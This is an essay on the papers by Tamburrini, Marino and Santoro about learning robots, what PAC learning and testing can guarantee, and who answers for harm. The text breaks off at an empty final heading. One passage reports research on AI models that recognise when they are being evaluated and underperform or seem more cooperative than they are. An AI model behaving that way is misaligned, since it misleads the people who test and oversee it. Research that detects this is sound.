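# Guglielmo Tamburrini, Dante Marino and Matteo Santoro on learning robots and responsibility for harm

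## The papers and the question they ask

A learning robot gets some of its rules of behaviour from data or experience, instead of getting them all from a programmer, as older machines did. Between 2006 and 2009 the Italian philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini wrote several papers about such robots, the main ones with Dante Marino and Matteo Santoro. The three men asked who answers for the damage a learning robot does if the people who build and sell it cannot tell exactly how it will behave in a customer's home. They accepted that nobody can fully predict such a machine, but held that the law can still find somebody to answer for the damage.

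### Three authors and a European project

Tamburrini took a doctorate in philosophy at Columbia University in 1987 and became professor of philosophy of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II. He has since retired from that post, according to his biography at Nexa, a research centre in Turin, and now works mostly on the ethics of AI, including its military uses. Before the robot papers, he had written on Karl Popper's answer to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. That background shows in the papers, which begin with what anyone can know about a machine that learns and then turn to blame and compensation.

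Marino worked as an administrative officer at a school in Naples. He and Tamburrini had already published an article in Italian in 2005 on the ethics of robotics, bionics and artificial intelligence. Santoro joined them for the 2008 article and was its first author.

The papers developed in connection with ETHICBOTS, a project on the ethics of robotics that the European Union funded from 2005 to 2008 and that Tamburrini coordinated from Naples. Nexa calls it the first European project on the subject. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists were to work with researchers in robotics and AI to study three ways of bringing people and machines together: people dealing with software agents ("softbots"), people sharing their surroundings with robots, and people with bionic devices physically joined to their bodies.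 A learning robot in the home falls under the second. The project's stated aims also included shifting attention from limiting research to encouraging and guiding it, an attitude the papers partly share.

Four texts matter here, and they overlap a good deal. The earliest is *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006), a six-page paper in the *International Review of Information Ethics*. In it, Marino and Tamburrini state the problem, use the theory of machine learning to explain why prediction fails, and reply to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued two years earlier that harm by learning machines may leave nobody responsible. They also ask who ought to write the rules for such cases. Their stated concern is what society would need in order to "license a sensible use" of learning robots in homes and offices, which suggests that they do not want a ban.

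Two years later, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini published a longer treatment, *Learning robots interacting with humans* (2008), in the journal *AI & Society*. The new material is mostly technical. They identify a range of background hypotheses, which are assumptions about the world or the data that a robot needs to learn successfully but that the data cannot prove. They also include more of the statistics of learning and sketch a programme of research into harmful errors, so that engineers can anticipate them and deal with them selectively. The article acknowledges EU funding under the ETHICBOTS contract number.

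The project's fifth report, D5, appeared in the same year. *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008) collects case studies from across the project. Its case study on learning robots parallels the *AI & Society* article and gives the fullest open account of why home robots have to learn.

The last text, *Robot ethics* (Tamburrini, 2009), is a chapter that Tamburrini wrote alone for a volume edited by Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg. In it, he asks more generally what the philosophy of science can contribute to the ethics of robots. He discusses human autonomy as well as responsibility, and examines models of how robots learn and how they interact with their environment. The core argument is in the earlier texts.

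### The user manual

Marino and Tamburrini introduce their problem with an assurance that buyers would like and that a learning robot's manual ought to contain: the machine is "guaranteed to behave so-and-so if normal operational conditions are fulfilled". Manuals for ordinary appliances come fairly close to this. A dishwasher's maker knows what the machine will do because its engineers wrote the programme. The maker can say that, with the door shut and the water on, the machine will heat to a certain temperature, run for a set time and stop.

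Suppose a robot has learned from examples how to clear a table. Its makers know the examples and the procedure that derived a rule from them. But Marino and Tamburrini thought that programmers and manufacturers may be unable to predict exactly what the rule will do at a table unlike any in the examples. They may therefore be unable to write an honest manual that includes the statement the buyer wants.

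The claim concerns only exact prediction, in the places where the maker intends people to use the robot. It doesn't cover a robot that its owner has tampered with or that someone has pushed down the stairs, because those aren't normal conditions. The hard case is a household where everybody follows the manual and the robot does damage anyway. The authors call the question of who is then responsible the "responsibility ascription problem" for learning robots.

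They expected the problem to spread beyond robots, since software agents use many of the same learning methods, and to get worse as designers combined learning with planning and initiative. An artificial agent can work through a complicated chain of planning before any human observer can understand what it is doing. It may also act on a guess about what its user wants, even when the user does not know or cannot say. The owner of such an agent in a household is poorly placed to step in, so having a person watch the machine, the usual fallback, gives less protection than it seems to.

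### Why a home robot has to learn

The D5 case study considers whether a manufacturer could preserve the guarantee by leaving out learning. It examines two ways of keeping people safe that would not require a robot to learn anything about them, and finds both inadequate outside the factory.

One policy is segregation. Industrial robots work behind fences, and people stay out while the machines are moving. This policy is crude, and it is imperfect even in industry, since Santoro and colleagues point to a significant number of accidents involving robots in factories and plants. It makes no sense in a home, where the robot is meant to share rooms with the people who live there.

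The other is the "unsociable robot", a machine that moves about among people but keeps away from anything that moves. The rule is easy to state, but Santoro and colleagues note that such a robot is much harder to build, since it must react in real time while planning its movements through a space of very many possible positions. They add that the known solutions become sharply less reliable as the surroundings get more cluttered and crowded. This would be a problem in a lived-in kitchen, though better engineering could perhaps fix it. Engineering could not fix the other defect, which Weber and colleagues illustrate with an elderly person who needs assistance. To help someone out of a chair or hand over a glass of water, a robot has to come close to a moving body, which the unsociable robot's rule forbids.

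That leaves robots that deal with people directly, in rooms that differ from one household to the next. No programmer can list in advance every chair, pet, staircase and habit. Marino and Tamburrini concluded that "it is likely" such robots would need to be able to learn general rules of behaviour from experience. This was a forecast more than a proof, and it has held up well. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports on humanoid robots from the Californian company Figure, which tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that Figure trained without its dataset of human behaviour. The gap suggests that much of a home robot's competence now comes from data, but the robots still fell short in 44% of trials, so a buyer might still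 ask about guarantees.

### How robots learn, then and now

Textbooks divide machine learning into three kinds, and the differences matter for what a maker can check before sale.

In supervised learning, a system is given examples with the right answers and has to find a rule that connects them. Suppose engineers want a household robot to recognise medicine bottles. They photograph a thousand objects and label each picture "medicine bottle" or "something else". They set aside, say, two hundred pictures as a test set and use the rest as a training set, on which a learning algorithm adjusts the system until its answers match the labels. Then they run the system on the test set. If it does about as well there as on the training set, they take this as evidence that it will also recognise the bottles in a customer's bathroom. The authors' argument depends mostly on this last step, because those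 bottles are in neither set.

In unsupervised learning, the system looks for structure in the data without any right answers to copy. A robot might group the objects in a kitchen by shape and size without anyone telling it which are cups and which are pans, or it might find regular patterns in a household's movements through the day. Because there are no labels to check the result against, a person has to judge whether the groups are useful.

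Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The robot acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on the result, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. A robot learning to open a cupboard might earn a point when the door swings open and lose one when it bangs the frame. The designer chooses what to reward, but nobody shows the robot the correct movement, and it sometimes finds one the designer had not thought of.

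In 2008 reinforcement learning, the third method, looked marginal for robots. According to the D5 case study, it had little use beyond control synthesis, which means working out the low-level controllers that turn an intended movement into motor commands. Part of the reason, according to Santoro and colleagues, was that the algorithms proposed for relaxing the constraints on such methods were usually intractable for all but the smallest problems. They added that the success of reinforcement learning also depends on conjectures about the environment, so it did not avoid the difficulty they saw in supervised learning.

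This description of the field is now out of date, though the part about control synthesis was shrewd. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes teaching a humanoid to walk by running thousands of simulated copies at once, each with slightly different physical properties, over varied ground and through trips and shoves. A few hours of computing gave years of simulated practice, and the resulting controller went onto the real robot without further tuning. Walking is arguably still a matter of control, so this success alone would not overturn the 2008 view, but success at household and workshop tasks does. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe RECAP, a method that combines human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts. Engineers have applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling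 boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failures.

Even so, reinforcement learning usually comes late in the process. The models that Kadam and Parsa survey begin as networks trained on images and text from the web, which engineers then adapt to produce robot movements. They do this mainly with demonstrations, in which human operators steer a robot through a task by remote control while the system records the camera images and the operator's actions. One influential model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of such recordings, and newer ones add thousands of hours of video of people using their own hands. Engineers then normally train the model further on the particular robot and task. Most robots stop learning when they go into service. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, count three stages of training for such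 models and observe that none of them updates the model with experience from deployment.

Learning from demonstrations is mostly supervised learning, with camera images in place of photographs and the operator's movements in place of labels. The authors concentrate on supervised learning, so their analysis is relevant to what is still the main method, now used at a scale they had no reason to expect.

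Marino and Tamburrini wrote of robots that learn "from experience" without settling whether this would happen before the sale or in the home. A robot that went on learning in the home could drift away from whatever its maker had tested. If it stops learning before it is sold, the maker at least knows that the network in the customer's kitchen is the one that passed the tests. That removes one source of surprise, but the robot is still applying a rule learned in other kitchens to a new one.

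Two claims in these papers need examination. The first is that nobody can guarantee in advance how a learning robot will behave, even in normal use. The authors support it with PAC learning, a mathematical theory of when a learner will probably make few errors, and with the problem of induction. The second is that somebody can still be held responsible for harm the robot causes. This contradicts Matthias, who argues that responsibility requires control. The second claim matters only if the first is true. If makers could foresee what their robots would do, a maker who sold a dangerous one would be responsible in the ordinary way, and learning robots would pose no special problem.

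## Why testing cannot guarantee what a learning robot will do

A rule that a robot derives from examples may be wrong about cases outside them. Tamburrini, Marino and Santoro call this epistemic risk. It includes harmless mistakes, such as putting a fork in the spoon drawer, as well as potentially dangerous ones, such as taking a pair of scissors for a toy. The size of the risk depends on the robot's background hypotheses, which its data cannot prove. Marino and Tamburrini considered PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which sets demanding standards for success, and concluded that it could not give a manufacturer the guarantee that buyers want.

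### What PAC learning promises

Suppose the table-clearing robot describes each object by ten yes/no features, such as whether it is a dish, whether it is empty and whether somebody is touching it. Its makers assume that the right rule is a conjunction, a list of features that must all be present or absent, such as "a dish, and empty, and nobody touching it". The robot starts with the strictest possible list and works through labelled examples. Whenever an example should be cleared away, the robot removes the requirements that the object doesn't meet. If the right rule really is a conjunction, the final list fits every example.

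Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, uses two numbers to describe how well such a rule will do at other tables. The first, ε, is the share of future cases that the rule may get wrong ("approximately"). The second, δ, is the chance that an unlucky set of examples leaves the learner with a rule that is wrong more often than ε allows ("probably"). A class of problems is PAC-learnable if some algorithm can make both numbers as small as desired, using random examples from any fixed distribution. The computing required must grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision demanded.

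For a learner that chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules and makes no mistakes on its training examples, this number of random examples is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules. The proof starts with a rule whose true error rate is above ε. Such a rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and gets m in a row right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ gives the formula.

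The robot's rule can require, forbid or ignore each of the ten features, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible conjunctions, and ln|H| is about 10.99. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the robot needs 100 × (10.99 + 4.61), or about 1,560 examples. The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* use the same count to show that conjunctions are PAC-learnable in general. Doubling the number of features squares the number of conjunctions but adds only about 1,100 examples.

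That is a strong result from very little data, but a kitchen robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day could get ten of them wrong every day and still be within the 1% bound. To bring this down to one expected error a year, the maker would need about 5.7 million examples. These are worst-case figures, and the robot may do much better, but the maker cannot guarantee that it will.

The small number of examples also depends on the assumption that the right rule is a conjunction. Ten yes/no features can describe 1,024 different objects. If the makers allowed every possible way of sorting these into "clear" and "leave", there would be 2^1024 candidate rules, and the formula would require about 71,000 examples, many times the number of different objects. For any object the robot had not yet seen, exactly half of the rules that fit its data would say "clear" and half "leave", so the data would give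 it no basis for choosing. Some background hypothesis has to narrow the choice, and the examples cannot establish that this hypothesis is correct.

### Objections that theory can answer

Marino and Tamburrini argue that such a guarantee will often be unavailable, partly because some simple-looking problems are provably not PAC-learnable. Their example is the class of rules that join two conjunctions with an "or". The table robot might need such a rule: clear the object if it is an empty dish that nobody is touching, or if it is paper and crumpled. They cite Pitt and Valiant's *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) for the proof.

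Pitt and Valiant proved a weaker result. It assumes that RP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly, differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, so the omission is minor. The result also requires the learner to give its answer in the same logical form, as two conjunctions joined by "or". This condition matters more, because *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* explains that a fast learner exists without it.

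The robot can learn the rule by rewriting it as a conjunction. "(A and B) or (C and D)" means the same as "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)", a conjunction whose parts are small "or" statements. Ten features yield 200 possible parts, and the robot can find the right ones by striking out the others, as before. This raises the bound from about 2,700 examples to about 14,300, but it avoids an impractical amount of computing. The form in which the robot writes its rule doesn't matter in a kitchen. If standard assumptions of cryptography hold, no fast learner can manage some harder classes, including general logical formulas, in any form. The paper's general point therefore holds, but its example is a poor one.

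PAC learning in its original form also assumes that the candidates include rules arbitrarily close to the right one. Marino and Tamburrini ask what this assumption could mean for a system that learns to recognise tigers from pictures. Nobody can write down the function that separates all pictures of tigers from all other pictures, so nobody can check whether H contains a rule close to it.

By the early 1990s theorists had a way around this, called agnostic learning. The learner picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the data, and the theory limits how much worse that candidate will do on new cases. For a finite H, (1/2ε²)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough to keep the true error rate from exceeding the training error rate by more than ε. The table robot would need about 78,000 examples, fifty times as many as before. The maker no longer has to specify the target, but has no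 guarantee of a low error rate. If the best available rule gets a fifth of the training cases wrong, the theory can guarantee only that it will get no more than roughly a fifth of new cases wrong.

Tamburrini, Marino and Santoro also raise the problem of wrong labels, which is smaller than they suggest if the mistakes are random. If a tired worker mislabels one picture in ten at random, the errors mostly cancel out as the number of pictures grows. Systematic mistakes do not cancel out. If everyone who labels the objects mistakes hearing aids for litter, the robot will learn to throw hearing aids away, and if the same people labelled the test set, testing will not reveal the error.

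Their remark about disasters is sounder, because the bound limits how often the robot errs but not how serious its errors are. Nine of the ten daily mistakes might be leaving dirty plates on the table, and the tenth might be lifting a pan of boiling water over a toddler. Theorists can give some errors more weight than others, but somebody must first know how much harm each kind of error would do.

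A more basic drawback of the formula is that it requires far more examples than the robots of 2026 have to learn from. A neural network with a billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can take 2^16,000,000,000 forms, so at a 1% error rate the formula requires more than a trillion examples. The 10,000 hours of recordings used to train the robot model π0 contain only 36 million seconds. Large networks usually perform far better than this calculation suggests, but their makers know this from testing them.

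### What a test can prove

Marino and Tamburrini object that a good score on the test set cannot exclude overfitting. By their definition, a rule overfits the training set if another candidate rule fits that set no better but does better over all cases. This can happen when the learner picks up a coincidence in the training examples. If every full glass in the training pictures happened to stand on a blue tablecloth, the robot may have learned to leave alone anything on a blue tablecloth.

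To show that overfitting is common, they quote Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) on a study of ID3, an algorithm that learns branching series of questions. Overfitting cut ID3's accuracy by 10–25% on most of the study's five tasks, all of which used noisy data.

A separate test set reveals much of this overfitting, but engineers can overfit the test set too if they use it repeatedly. Suppose they try a hundred versions of a robot's vision system on the same 200 pictures, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 95% by luck. Engineers who keep that version and report its score will mislead themselves and their customers about how accurate it is.

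Makers can avoid this problem by using a fresh test set only once. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 new trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The maker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, regardless of how the robot learned or how large its network is. Tamburrini, Marino and Santoro give too little credit to what such a test can establish.

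A failure rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost one failure a day for a robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day. To show with the same confidence that the robot fails less than once a year, the maker would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure and, strictly speaking, would have to start again after every update to the network. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the robot will meet in use.

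### Cases unlike the tests

PAC learning depends on the same assumption. Marino and Tamburrini observe that it relieves instructors of having to pick "suitable" examples, because random ones will do. But the random examples have to come from the distribution the robot will later face, and nobody can draw a random sample from future conditions. In practice, the maker relies on the background hypothesis that its data are representative.

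In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro and colleagues use a toy example with a straight line and a curve. An invented case shows how two such rules can both fit the data but give different predictions elsewhere. Suppose engineers measure how far a robot rolls after it starts to brake. They try speeds between 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second and find a straight line that fits every measurement to within half a centimetre. The real stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, but over that narrow range the curve is almost straight. At 1.2 metres per second, the line predicts that the robot will stop within 48 centimetres, but it needs 72. The engineers could not have found the error by taking another thousand measurements at the old speeds unless those measurements were accurate to a few millimetres.

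With a real robot, engineers may not know which differences matter. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, points out that they usually collect training data in more controlled places than those where the robot will work, and that even designers find it very hard to predict performance in settings only slightly different from the tested ones. One of her examples is a team of robots that searches a building for victims after a gas leak. The robots can have long-range sensors and move slowly, or short-range sensors and move fast, and nobody can tell which is better for that building without sending them in. Schiaffonati calls this severe uncertainty, meaning that it is hard even to attach a probability to it, so the ε and δ of PAC learning cannot express it.

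She may be too pessimistic about simulation, as the success of Figure's walking controller suggests, but Figure's engineers had anticipated the differences that mattered.

Driverless cars have recently met conditions that the company running them did not anticipate. In April and May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, identified at least 13 cases of its cars driving into freeway sections closed for construction. According to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026), the US road safety regulator gave two possible reasons: the software missed the closure signs, or it prioritized avoiding other hazards. A recall listing, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), records that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June to keep the cars out of such zones.

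On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. California then barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

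Waymo attributed the failures to unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both statements can be true, because cars can have a good average record and still do badly in a rare situation. The June update presumably passed the company's own tests, and the cars then met closures that those tests did not cover well enough. Similarly, most of the incidents in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses came after it had deployed a fix. Its software combines learned and hand-written parts, and the fault could lie in either, so the episode is better evidence about unrepresentative tests than about learning.

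A test may also be unrepresentative because a system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examines advanced AI models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on a model that regularly considered that it might be under evaluation. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes models that underperform on tests of their abilities or appear more cooperative than they are. For such a system, 3,000 clean trials would show only how it behaves in trials. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates real use more closely, which should help if the imitation is good enough.

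This evidence comes from language models and software agents built on them, and it does not show that any household robot behaves this way. But many robot models now start from networks trained on text and images from the web, so the possibility is less remote than it was in 2006. Marino and Tamburrini had no reason then to include a background hypothesis that a robot acts the same in a trial as outside one.

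Combining several learned modules in one robot adds another risk, because the background hypotheses behind them may conflict. Suppose one team trains a driving module on recordings from corridors, where people step aside, and another trains a handover module on people in armchairs, who stay where they are. Each module passes its own tests. Then the robot brings a glass of water to somebody standing in a doorway. The driving module keeps the robot moving on the assumption that the person will step aside, while the handover module extends the arm on the assumption that the person will stay put. Testing the modules separately would not reveal this conflict, however many trials each team ran.

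### The problem of induction

A maker could try to show that its test kitchens were representative by comparing them with more kitchens. A match would show that the two samples resembled each other, but not that either resembled the kitchens nobody had visited. Marino and Tamburrini conclude that justifying the background hypothesis appears to be as hard as justifying the inductive conclusions of scientists or anyone else. David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century when he argued that reasoning from past experience to future cases already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

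The comparison is weaker than it seems, because Hume's problem of induction applies to dishwashers too. A dishwasher's maker assumes that water and steel will behave tomorrow as they did yesterday, and still guarantees the machine. The problem of induction alone therefore can't explain why the maker of a learning robot cannot guarantee what it will do.

The makers of a learning robot have little to go on besides test scores. The dishwasher's engineers can explain why its programme will work in a kitchen they have never seen, using physics that has held up in many other machines. By contrast, as Schiaffonati describes it, a designer who uses machine learning chooses a family of models and lets an algorithm build the actual model from data. The designer may then be unable to explain why the model gives one answer and not another, which makes it hard to tell in which kitchens it will fail. This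 is a difference of degree, and better methods for inspecting networks could reduce it.

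## Whether anyone is responsible for harm that no one could predict

It can seem unfair to blame the maker of a learning robot for a failure if the maker cannot tell in which homes the robot will fail. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued from this that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. Marino and Tamburrini agreed that such machines are hard to predict, but thought he had inferred too much from that difficulty.

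### The robot pet and the child

In 1999 Sony began selling AIBO, a robot pet that could learn to respond to words and to move in new ways. Matthias imagines a more advanced version that keeps adjusting its gait in its owner's flat. It learns by trial and error to gallop, because galloping reduces friction with the floor and makes the battery last longer. One day it gallops into a small child and injures them. Nobody programmed or told the robot to gallop. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

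With an ordinary machine, the manual usually settles who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, and so gives the user control over the machine and responsibility for it. Somebody who burns a house down with a working candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that. The robot's gallop fits neither case. The parents could not have read about it in the manual, and it is hard to call a defect, since the manufacturer designed the robot to find better ways of moving.

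Marino and Tamburrini restate the argument in four steps:

1. The programmers, manufacturers and users of a learning robot may be unable to predict what it will do in normal use, and so to choose their own actions accordingly.
2. They therefore lack full control over the chain of events that leads from building the robot to the damage.
3. A person is responsible for something only if that person has control over it (the "control requirement").
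4. Nobody else can be responsible either, which leaves a responsibility gap.

Matthias says a person has control when they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives to choose from. He thinks makers gradually lose this control as they move from writing rules to training neural networks. An engineer can read and correct a list of written rules, but a neural network contains no such list. Makers lose more control when a robot keeps learning in use, as the robot pet does, though most robots in 2026 do not.

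Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. He concludes that people without enough control are neither to blame nor liable for the damage, and that it would be unjust to treat them as if they were. He wants moral practice and legislation to change, and doesn't propose to ban learning machines, which he thinks society cannot do without.

He also considers whether statistics could give makers enough control, but rejects the idea in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of adaptive lifts perform within 1% of their best, this doesn't guarantee that they won't make errors, so it doesn't help settle the question of responsibility.

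This argument is too quick, because a company can have control over a risk without having control over each injury. Suppose a company sells 100,000 robot pets and knows from its tests that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a child in a year. It should expect ten injuries a year, and if the injuries are independent, the chance of a year without any is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The company cannot predict which children the robots will hurt, or how, but it knows that they will almost certainly hurt some. It can limit the robot's speed, pad its edges or decide not to sell it, so it would deserve blame if it ignored the risk. Matthias allows that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point.

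Marino and Tamburrini could have pressed this objection. They remark in passing that "control" has several interpretations and that the choice between them matters for people's moral duties, but their main reply is different.

### Paying for what one did not control

Marino and Tamburrini accept that moral responsibility requires control, but deny that every other kind of responsibility does. Courts have long dealt with damage that has no clear causal chain and nobody obvious to blame. The law can hold parents responsible for what their children do, pet owners for their animals, factory owners for their workers and producers for their goods. For producers, Marino and Tamburrini cite the principle *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, that whoever takes the benefits also bears the burdens. On this principle, a producer's expected profit is reason enough to make it pay for injuries to workers, consumers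 or the wider public.

In cases like these, somebody has to identify the kinds of damage a robot might do, decide which of them society can tolerate, and settle how to distribute compensation, instead of looking for a culprit. The manufacturer of the robot pet would pay the child's medical bills because it earns money by putting such robots into homes, and nobody would have to accuse an engineer of wrongdoing.

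The 2008 paper adds that leaving the victim without compensation also offends the sense of justice to which Matthias appeals when he objects to holding people responsible for a machine they could not control. Matthias has a partial answer. In another of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. The injured child might therefore get help under his scheme too, but from the public. The principle *ubi commoda ibi incommoda* gives a reason to make the manufacturer pay instead.

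In 2008, Tamburrini, Marino and Santoro held that producers who ignore accepted standards for learning systems are morally responsible for harm as well as liable for it. On their view, harm can lack someone to blame only when the robot's makers were careful.

Tamburrini, Marino and Santoro answer Matthias on liability but not on blame. He claimed that the makers of learning machines cannot justly be held liable, and they give a reason why makers can be. Making a company pay for damage out of its profits does not accuse it of wrongdoing, so it is not obviously the injustice he feared. They write that the alleged gap "concerns moral responsibility ascriptions only", which leaves the half of his conclusion about blame unrefuted. Yet they conclude that learning robots present "no responsibility gaps", which is more than they have shown.

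### Parents, pets and producers

The analogies do not all support the same conclusion. Marino and Tamburrini describe the parents who have to pay as those who failed to provide adequate education, care and surveillance, which is a kind of fault. Their position resembles that of a manufacturer who trained a robot carelessly, so the comparison is of little help in judging a manufacturer who did everything right.

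Comparing robots to pets raises a different difficulty. When a dog bites a neighbour, the neighbour normally seeks compensation from the owner, not the breeder. Applied to robots, the analogy would make the household pay, although the household knows far less about the robot than its maker does. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers extending Britain's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. The user would be the "keeper" and would be strictly liable (liable without fault) for an agent known to be dangerous. But Krook recognises that an agent may never have misbehaved before, leaving the keeper without warning, so foreseeability would still matter even though the analogy was supposed to make it unnecessary.

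The comparison with factory owners is difficult because an employer usually pays for harm when a worker has done something wrong, and a robot cannot be careless, at least in the legal sense. Lawyers would first have to define bad conduct by a robot, perhaps by comparing it with a careful person doing the same job.

The producer is the closest match, and not only because it profits. A manufacturer sees the accident records of thousands of identical robots, while a parent has one child to learn from. The manufacturer can also spread the cost of injuries. If ten injuries a year cost €50,000 each, a company with 100,000 robots in use can cover them with €5 per robot a year. But the Latin principle does not always single out the producer, because a family that saves hours of housework also benefits from its robot, and a programmer who gives control software away may earn nothing from it.

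Marino and Tamburrini warn against underestimating how hard it is to adapt the old rules to learning robots. They find it significant that the closest comparisons are with children and animals, whose behaviour is flexible and intelligent, rather than with other machines.

### What compensation leaves out

The parents of the injured child might want an explanation, or an assurance that it will not happen again, as well as money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only a gap in culpability, where nobody is a fit target of blame. They add a gap in moral accountability, where people cannot explain their decisions, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI. There is a similar gap in public accountability when officials rely on a private company's system and cannot explain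 the result to citizens. The fourth gap is in active responsibility, where engineers, managers or users do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the will to fulfil it.

They warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules can solve all of these problems. Liability requires provable harm, so a company that takes a serious risk but happens to cause no provable harm pays nothing. A rich company can treat compensation as a running cost. The warning only partly applies to Marino and Tamburrini, because they also assign duties to scientists and engineers before any harm occurs. But their account of liability gives the parents no right to an explanation.

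Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give reason to think that the gap in blame is smaller than Matthias supposed. They discuss a crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, who had failed to intervene. They would also hold responsible the company, which chose to test unsafe features on public roads, and the state authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology firms. People at Uber could control the decision to run the tests without foreseeing that particular crash. Similarly, somebody at the robot pet's manufacturer decided to let the pet's gait vary freely in homes with small children.

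Some harm will remain that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that this need not trouble anyone, because bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people know roughly what proper precautions are for a bridge but dispute what they are for AI, and that leaving engineers to settle the dispute would let them judge their own work. The reply is convincing for home robots now, but it will become less so if experience produces standards that outsiders can check.

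Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, opposes both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technological entities. Marino and Tamburrini are hard to classify because they speak of bridging the gap but also say that it does not exist. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, nearly reverses their position, arguing that there is no gap in culpability but that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

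Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), proposes a form of moral responsibility that requires neither fault nor foresight. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the child's parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and it applies to anyone who causes a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Unlike strict liability, which can require even a careful person to pay or accept punishment, it lets the driver clear himself of blame by showing that he took due care.

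Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol designed its software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software's mistake and the tyres' poor grip together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan both have to answer for it, and so do any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. Kiener therefore thinks many people are responsible, whereas Matthias thought no one was.

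This reply to Matthias is stronger than it may seem, because it fits his own account of responsibility. He says that a responsible person either should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a fit target of reactions such as resentment and praise. Kiener's lorry driver is responsible in the first sense without having controlled the outcome. If that is right, some moral responsibility does not require control either, and Marino and Tamburrini conceded more than they needed to.

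Not everyone accepts this argument. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener himself calls the argument an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. He also allows that "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough of an answer, but hearing this from fifty engineers in turn may give the parents little comfort.

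### Crimes and weapons

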